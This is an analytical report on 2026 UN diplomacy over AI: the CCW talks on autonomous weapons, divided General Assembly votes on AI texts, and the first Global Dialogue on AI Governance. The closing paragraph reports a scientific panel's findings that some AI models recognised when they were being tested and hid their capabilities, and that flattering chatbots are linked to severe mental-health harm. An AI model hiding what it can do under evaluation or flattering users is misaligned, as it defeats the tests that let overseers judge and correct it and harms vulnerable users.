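The parties to the CCW last banned or restricted the use of a weapon in May 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. In November 2003 they adopted a binding protocol on clearing unexploded shells and bombs after a war, but it does not ban or restrict the use of any weapon. Some press coverage of the 2026 conference overlooked this protocol and said that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats that claim from the Guardian.

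### From eleven principles to a draft

The talks began with informal meetings in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every party can take part in the group, whereas the UN's cyber expert groups had no more than 25 members.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The principles do not specify how much control a person must have or name any system that a state must not build.

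Most later proposals have had two parts. The first would ban systems that nobody could use lawfully, such as a weapon whose effects its operators cannot predict or limit. The second would restrict the remaining systems, for example by limiting the kinds of target they may attack, or how long and over how large an area they may operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants both parts to be stricter. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning any system designed or used to target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a bridge that an army is using.

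The convention's five-yearly review conference in 2021 let the talks continue without a specific goal. Campaigners concluded that the CCW had failed. UNA-UK, a British pro-UN association, wrote that a process outside the convention was now likely and looked like the only way forward. No such treaty process followed, although the General Assembly held consultations on the subject in New York in 2025.

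In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more concrete task. They were to "further consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument, again by consensus and without deciding its legal form (text reproduced by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, working from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

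### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's last session ended on Friday 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus, but only after the chair and a few delegations had cut a good deal from it.

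One deletion shows why the drafting was so hard. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, the chair, In den Bosch, removed a paragraph the day before the report was adopted. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening states' duties under existing law. The matter was left to possible future negotiations.

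The adopted report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the group had never managed before. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, described it as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The adopted report also affirms that humanitarian law applies, calls for control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with it, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

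Governments discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States praised the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement. Brazil complained that the final text had dropped the references to reliability, predictability and traceability found in every earlier version, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

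Governments also disagreed about the content of the report they had just adopted. France told the meeting that the report confirmed the two-part approach of prohibitions and restrictions, while Cuba regretted that it did not reflect that approach.

### Russia's objection to observers

The Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. Its first obstacle was a procedural dispute rather than a disagreement about weapons. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings in the week before the conference had ended without adopting an agenda, because Russia wanted to limit when observer organisations could speak. Russia's target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine.

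Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers say. Britain, Panama and the United States also objected to the conditions.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference on its opening Monday. CCW delegates cannot settle even a procedural dispute like this by majority vote. The convention was already functioning poorly. The parties had cut their 2025 annual meeting to a single day, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

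### The competing plans

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol and finish them within a year. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on the subject, proposed allowing two years, until 2028. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Peru's plan, while only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

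The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. At the September meeting its delegation had already asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and specialist subgroups, arguing that the legal and technical questions needed more detailed work. The argument was reasonable, since the experts had not settled, for example, when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it, but a long mandate also suits a government that does not want a treaty.

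Britain, France and Germany took a position between the seven states and the United States. In September, France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to work on any mandate that everyone could support. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus on the experts' report, and Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without saying it should be binding. France and Germany, together with Belgium and Singapore, had also circulated a paper setting out the options, including carrying on as before.

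Russia left little room for compromise. It told the September meeting that existing law already covered these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Yet it called the CCW the best possible forum for the subject, described discussion elsewhere as counterproductive, and wanted the expert group to continue as a place for discussion.

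### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The final bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. It describes how the proposed mandate changed over the week:

| Time | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
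| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the legal form in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Still a protocol, but of a kind nobody could explain |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a protocol |
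| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Binding force left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference adopted the final version of the text just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

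Campaigners treated the change of verb as a defeat, but a UN mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. However, that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW mandate refers only to an instrument.

The new mandate to write an "instrument" does not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosives left behind after war, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. But talks on cluster munitions, which began with a similarly open mandate in 2007, ended in 2011 without agreement. The new mandate also goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the group now has to write an instrument and not just a list of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu,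 the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What the Swiss president could do

Julien Thöni, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, presided over the conference. The president of such a meeting decides who speaks and when, suspends sessions, consults delegations privately and chooses when to put a text to them. These powers matter when a conference runs out of time, because delegations that might resist a compromise on Wednesday may accept it at four on Saturday morning. Germany and other EU members defended the president's powers in the dispute over observers, arguing that Russia's conditions would let one delegation take over decisions that belong to the president.

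Thöni could not call a vote on the mandate or the agenda, or make Russia accept wording it had rejected. Presidents of other conferences have occasionally declared consensus over an objection, as the Mexican president of the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún did over Bolivia's protests. But Bolivia was not essential to an agreement on emissions, while Russia is one of the main military powers that the CCW exists to include. Russia could have refused to take part in later work if Thöni had overruled it.

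Switzerland did not get the result it wanted either, despite holding the presidency. In September the Swiss delegation had said that its goal was a legally binding instrument within the CCW, and that merely continuing the discussions would not match the urgency of the issue. After the conference, Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty.

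### A large majority and a stalled forum

Weeks before the conference, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. That is more than two and a half times the tipping point of about 65 states. The figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

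The two results are compatible because the First Committee decides by majority and can only recommend, while the CCW can start work on binding rules but needs the consent of every party. A vote in the First Committee also commits a government to very little. The 2025 version of the resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and a state could vote for this without deciding whether it wanted a treaty.

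Fewer states support a binding instrument when the proposal is more specific. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of an instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. About a dozen supported the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots also has an interest in a high count, and the conference held no recorded vote that could be used to check the figure.

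Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The number rose to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the states ready to negotiate included 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's membership.

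In the First Committee, by contrast, the number of states voting in favor has barely changed. The ICRC reports that 164 states supported an earlier resolution, which Austria introduced in 2023. The United States voted for that resolution but joined Russia in voting against the 2025 version. That one change greatly reduced the chance that a norm would constrain the countries developing the most advanced weapons.

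Nobody knows how many governments in Geneva opposed a treaty mandate. The objections reported in the last hours came from Russia, so the United States, which had also opposed the mandate, did not need to object to each word. Neither did any other government that privately hoped for a weak result.

### Stay, or leave as with mines

Supporters of the CCW argue that rules on these weapons would achieve little unless the states that build them take part. Singapore said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because it feared that separate forums would deepen divisions. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red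 Cross step up call for international rules*.

The presence of the military powers had some effect on the text. The United States, Russia and China all accepted a common description of an autonomous weapon, which any later treaty could use. They also accepted that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. But after more than twelve years of talks, Russia is still not persuaded that any new restriction is necessary, and the American position has hardened. The case for staying in the talks may rest only on the hope that these states will one day accept a binding rule, and there is little sign of that yet.

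The other option is to write a treaty elsewhere and let the reluctant states stay out. The day before the review week began, Løvold quoted the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urging Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against land mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The CCW parties' revised 1996 rules on mines fell short of a ban, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate one. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate on them.

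About 160 states now belong to the land mine treaty and about 110 to the one on cluster munitions. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. The treaties also seem to have influenced states that never joined. For example, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing difficulties with sales and the political environment.

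The record since 2022 is less encouraging. Russia and Ukraine, neither a party to the cluster munitions treaty, have both used cluster munitions, and the United States, also outside the treaty, has supplied them to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. Some governments decided that observing a ban had become too dangerous when they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never accepted it. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would likely face more pressure to abandon it, because armies expect these weapons to be more useful than mines.

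A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. An inspector can recognise a mine and count a stockpile, but autonomy may be a setting in a drone's software, and the wreckage may not show whether a person approved the target. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions relied on photographs of injured people and unexploded devices that plainly came from the banned weapon. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would often have to prove first that the weapon was autonomous.

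A treaty outside the CCW could still be useful, provided its supporters did not expect it to restrain Russia. It could set a precise rule for its members' own armies and for domestic companies that sell components or finance production. The ICRC's proposed ban on systems that target people would be a good candidate for this rule, because it would apply to a weapon's design and to the orders given to its operators, both of which states could examine in their own forces.

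States could also negotiate elsewhere while the expert group continues its work until 2028. This might give the majority some leverage, because Russia dislikes other forums and a CCW text would be its best chance of influencing the rules. So far the threat to negotiate elsewhere has not been credible. Campaigners predicted an outside process in 2021, but five years later the states that wanted a treaty were still asking the CCW for a mandate.

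A less drastic option is to use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider new protocols. At the September meeting, Panama suggested looking at this article. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate. But Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols the same way the convention was adopted, which was by consensus. The majority could therefore start negotiations without Russia's permission, but Russia could still veto the resulting protocol.

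The veto can also work against the military powers. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions but permitted others that the 2008 treaty bans. About 50 states, many of them members of that treaty, blocked the protocol because they thought it would give new legitimacy to weapons the treaty had outlawed. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise block a weak text if one comes before the parties in 2028.

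### The four tests

The experts' September report and the November mandate both pass the procedural test, since the parties adopted them by consensus. This is less significant than it may seem, because the CCW adopts texts only by consensus. The proposal to negotiate a binding protocol fails the test because it did not win consensus, despite support from a clear majority.

All 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted the report's call for control and human judgement. Campaigners count 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, more than enough to pass the minimum, but the United States and Russia are not among them. China did not commit itself in September, asking only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

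The report's call for human control is too vague. Italy noted in September that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", and Russia maintains that each state should choose its own methods. A commander who approves every target and one who activates a drone swarm and then stops supervising it could both claim to exercise control. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is much more precise, but no consensus text contains it.

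As of December 2026, the Geneva talks have not yet changed military practice. The United States has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in its own autonomous weapons since 2012, two years before the talks began, so the talks did not produce that policy. In September, the United States and India both suggested that governments should tell one another how they apply the law or the agreed principles to these weapons. If governments do so in 2027 and 2028, outsiders will have better evidence of whether any army has changed its conduct.

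## UN texts on AI: from adoption without a vote to divided votes

Russia could block a treaty mandate at the weapons conference because no state there could call a vote. Any state can call one in the General Assembly, but for several years none did so on civilian AI. Governments adopted the four main UN texts on the subject without a vote between November 2021 and August 2025. In 2026 they voted twice, by 117 to 2 in February and by 79 to 57 in November.

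### UNESCO's Recommendation

The earliest of these texts came from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its 193 members, including China, adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It consists of four broad values, ten principles such as privacy and human oversight, and advice on eleven policy areas, from data to health. Governments could follow most of this advice in many ways, but two sentences are unusually blunt for a UN text, and China did not object to either. One rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the other rejects handing life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

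The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, took no part in the adoption because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023 and announced two years later that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. The State Department complained that the agency promoted "divisive social and cultural causes", focused too much on the UN's development goals and had admitted Palestine as a member, but it did not mention AI.

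UNESCO offers a readiness assessment to help governments apply the Recommendation. It is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. By UNESCO's count, about 70 countries had started or finished one by mid-2025, a little over a third of its members. Chile was the first to finish and then revised its national AI policy. The assessment is meant to find gaps and does not check whether a government follows the Recommendation, so a country could complete it and continue mass surveillance.

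### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the negotiations on the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024. Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024) reports that the resolution mirrored an executive order President Biden had signed the previous October. According to the Morning Star, 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Assembly promoted AI for development and called on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. It also stressed "the urgency of achieving global consensus", as the Jersey Evening Post quoted at the time.

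China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It dealt with capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. According to the extract in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, the Assembly stressed the need for adequate public and private financing and for the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase protects the owners of technology, who can refuse to share it if they dislike the terms.

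Agreement was relatively easy in 2024. Each of the two leading AI powers sponsored a resolution on the aspect of AI it cared about most and accepted the other's. Neither resolution required a government to spend a particular sum or restrict a particular company.

### The scientific panel and the first vote

In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about AI governance. The Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. Once a year, the panel's 40 experts assess research on the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society.

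The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although it called for one on another text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That text was a routine one about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and the United States cast the only vote against it. The European Union's speaker said the consensus on the AI resolution sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant.

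Four weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as reported in Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The Dialogue launched that same week.

The next formal step was to appoint the panel. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 names came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's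 close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a large state-owned bank.

### The American objection and the Group of 77's reply

The American delegate described the panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Eight days later, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios added an economic argument. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control".

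The legal part of this argument is weak. The UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and gives it the task of promoting economic and social cooperation. The United States had itself used the Assembly for an AI resolution less than two years earlier. AI also affects human rights, which the American delegate listed among the UN's core missions. And the panel cannot regulate anyone. Resolution 79/325 requires its annual report to be "non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a risk but not tell governments what to do about it.

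The political part is stronger. In September 2026 Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments in order to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. If they succeed, negotiators can reuse the wording in later resolutions. A government that wants no global rules therefore has a reason to object while the texts are still harmless.

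Uruguay's delegate replied in February for the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China. The delegate called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that a member had called a vote on such an important matter. The bloc mainly wants a say in AI governance. The 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives the UN's advisory body examined have few other places to be heard. Washington's offer to work with like-minded nations instead does little for countries it does not invite.

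Many of the Group's own members were still absent in February. If all 27 EU states voted in favour, as their joint statement welcoming the panel suggests, no more than 90 of the 117 votes came from the Group, and at least 44 of its members did not vote for the panel. Apart from Paraguay and Tunisia, those members must have been absent. Small missions miss many votes, so the absences need not mean that those governments had doubts, but they do make the Group's support look less solid than its speeches suggest.

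### The Russian draft of November 2026

The second vote took place in late November in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution on AI governance. According to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, the draft's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The text had 13 paragraphs, did not cover military uses of AI, and included a clause on respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

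The draft's stated purpose was to take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm member states' support for both. It also affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives the fullest description, based on the account of Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov. The draft called for technology transfer, stronger technical capacity in developing countries, the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", a term governments use for control over the data, networks and software in their own countries.

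Chumakov said Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the negotiations. Other delegations had accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary, and giving too much attention to open-source technology, which anyone may copy and modify.

These changes did not satisfy the critics. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The Russian accounts report 42 abstentions. This report uses the UN figure, but the difference does not affect the outcome because abstentions do not count as votes under the Assembly's rules.

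The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance there. Ireland was probably referring to the review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, describes the Dialogue's common understandings as an input to that review. On this reading, Russia was asking the Assembly to endorse conclusions that the co-chairs had not yet begun to negotiate.

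Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the panel and the Dialogue already had. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

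After the vote, Chumakov said Russia had not set out to split the consensus on AI. He said some states had opposed the priority the draft gave to helping developing countries and its concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

The committee has approved the draft, and the Assembly's plenary is due to consider it in December 2026. The same 193 states can vote in both, so the plenary result is unlikely to be very different.

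### Counting states and counting computers

The two votes of 2026 look like strong, modest or very little support, depending on how support is measured. The table compares three measures. The last column uses the UN scientific panel's figures, which give the United States about 75 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. These figures are recent, so they are only a rough guide to the earlier texts.

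| Text | Result (yes–no–abstain) | Support among all members | Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes | Supporters' share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | No vote | 100% of UNESCO members | – | About 25% |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | No vote | 100% | – | About 100% |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | No vote | 100% | – | About 100% |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote | 100% | – | About 100% |
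| Panel appointments, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | 61% | 98% | 15–25% |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | 41% | 58% | 15–25% with China, under 10% without |

The 100 per cent figure for the texts adopted without a vote counts every state that did not object as a supporter, which is generous. The February range assumes that China voted in favour, because it is not among the four states that opposed or abstained and its delegate spoke afterwards about what the panel should work on. Neither EconoTimes nor the Russian reports include China's November vote. Even if China supported the draft, the true figure is probably close to 15 per cent, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Norway, which hold much of the remaining 10 per cent, were on the other side.

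Support for a text differs so much when measured by states and by computing power because each state has one vote, while most computing power is in the United States and China. When the United States switches from supporting a text to opposing it, support falls by half a percentage point among states and by 75 points in computing power. A text backed by every country except the United States and China would have the support of 99 per cent of the membership but only about 10 per cent of the computing power.

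Which measure matters depends on what the norm is for. Computing power matters most for a rule on training the most powerful models, and much less for a norm against using AI to score citizens, because every government can decide how its own police and welfare offices use AI, and even a modest system can do the damage. A text on capacity-building falls between the two. The states that want help have enough votes to pass it, but states that voted against the Russian draft hold most of the computing power and much of the money. Whether a rule is fair also doesn't depend on its supporters' share of computing power. If influence followed hardware, the countries least able to protect themselves would have the least say.

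### Content, sponsor or forum?

When the Assembly voted in February on a list of 40 people for the panel, the American delegate objected to the panel as an institution. The United States had let the panel's terms pass in August, and they had not changed since. The United States has also shifted its position on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning that it could lead to a global governance regime.

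The United States also opposes UN texts on subjects other than AI. The Russian draft was one of 13 texts that the Second Committee approved that day, and 12 of the 13 went to a recorded vote. The United States voted against a resolution on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. A recorded vote on an AI text in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a dispute about AI than it would have been in 2024, when the United States was more willing to join a consensus.

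But American hostility to the UN cannot explain the other 56 votes against the Russian draft. The EU and Switzerland had welcomed the panel in February, so they do not object to the UN discussing AI. Western states had also accepted capacity-building and technology transfer in the Chinese resolution of 2024, which fits poorly with Chumakov's explanation that they opposed help for developing countries. In September 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on rapid technological change and the development goals by 157 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to a table of votes from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025).

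The draft may still have lost votes because of some of its content. "Digital sovereignty" can mean a country's freedom to choose its own suppliers or a government's power to decide what its citizens may read. Western governments have resisted the second meaning throughout the cyber talks.

Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too, although none of the objections reported by EconoTimes mention it. Russia is at war with Ukraine, and its co-sponsors included North Korea. Not all developing countries supported the draft. Russia, Belarus and Mexico are not members of the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the 79 votes in favour came from the Group's 134 members, and at least 58 members voted against, abstained or were absent. On the same day, a resolution on trade and development passed by 134 votes to 3.

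On the available evidence, the United States objects mainly to the forum, while the Europeans and their partners objected mainly to the timing and procedure, and perhaps to the sponsor. The consultations in 2027 will help test this, because the co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who are unlikely to be suspected of acting for Russia. If they propose similar language on development and the Europeans accept it, the content was not the main problem in November. If the Europeans refuse again, Chumakov will have a better case. The United States is unlikely to accept the language either way.

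### The four tests

The UNESCO Recommendation, the two resolutions of 2024 and resolution 79/325 all pass the procedural test for consensus because they were adopted without a vote. The panel appointments and the Russian draft went to a vote, so they fail it. Passing the test can mean little, since the United States denounced the institutions created by resolution 79/325 within a month of its adoption.

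Each of the six texts had the backing of more than 65 states. The two 2024 resolutions are the only ones that both the United States and China actively worked for. The appointments received nearly twice the minimum number of votes, but the United States did not support them. The Russian draft cleared the minimum by only 14 votes, and the United States and much of Europe opposed it.

The UNESCO sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance comes closest to passing the test of precision. An outsider could recognise a government that gives its citizens a general score for their behaviour, though governments would argue about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. The Assembly's call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law is weaker, because each government judges its own compliance. Resolution 79/325 is precise about the number of experts and the dates and places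 of the first two Dialogues, but those are instructions for running UN bodies, not rules for how states should behave.

Resolution 79/325 has had the clearest practical results, since the panel is at work and the first Dialogue has met. Changes in how states act are harder to find, and as of December 2026 the other adopted texts have not yet clearly produced any. Chile's revised policy is modest evidence of UNESCO's influence. The EU has banned social scoring by law, but the European Commission had proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ten months after the General Assembly had adopted a resolution modelled on it.

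## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The meeting took place between that year's two divided votes, and governments did not vote on anything there. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

Resolution 79/325 had asked the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation on AI and help countries learn from one another. It named seven subjects, which the organisers grouped into four themes, according to the United Nations:

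- the opportunities that AI offers and its wider effects on society;
- the gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of national approaches;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' figures reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the United Nations' transcript of the last afternoon, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar gives higher figures of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states. Some of those registered probably did not attend.

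### A summary and no negotiated text

The Dialogue ended without a declaration. López and Tammsaar later published a summary of what they had heard, and governments did not negotiate its wording. This avoided a negotiation that could easily have failed. The United States, which already opposed the Dialogue, could have voted against a draft declaration. The November vote on Russia's draft shows how easily even governments that support the Dialogue can disagree about a text on it.

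The drawback is that no government has accepted any of the summary's wording, so negotiators cannot reuse it as agreed language. The co-chairs alone decided what counted as convergence. States that disagreed had no reason to object or dissociate themselves, so a state's silence is even weaker evidence of support than silence during a consensus adoption.

### 1,500 submissions

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most other groups ranked safety first. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society organisations sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*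 (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

The rankings are based on submissions from people and organisations that chose to write, so they are not a poll. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had sent one submission, governments would account for only about an eighth of the total. A network that urged its members to write could also have raised its own cause in the rankings. The submissions are good evidence of which problems organised groups care about, and they show interest well beyond rich countries. They cannot show how many states, or how much of the public, would put safety first.

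The split between governments and everyone else may still be real, since a ministry needs staff and computers before it can regulate. But a government that puts capacity first does not necessarily care less about safety. Pakistan's delegate told the Dialogue that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", so the ability to test AI systems is itself part of safety.

### The scientific panel's first report

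The first morning was devoted to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had appointed its 40 members in February over American opposition. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel had about three months to produce a preliminary report.

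In that report, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations transcript of the opening session, Bengio told delegates that no known technique guarantees that an AI system will follow instructions, and that some leading models had recognised when people were testing them and hidden what they could do.

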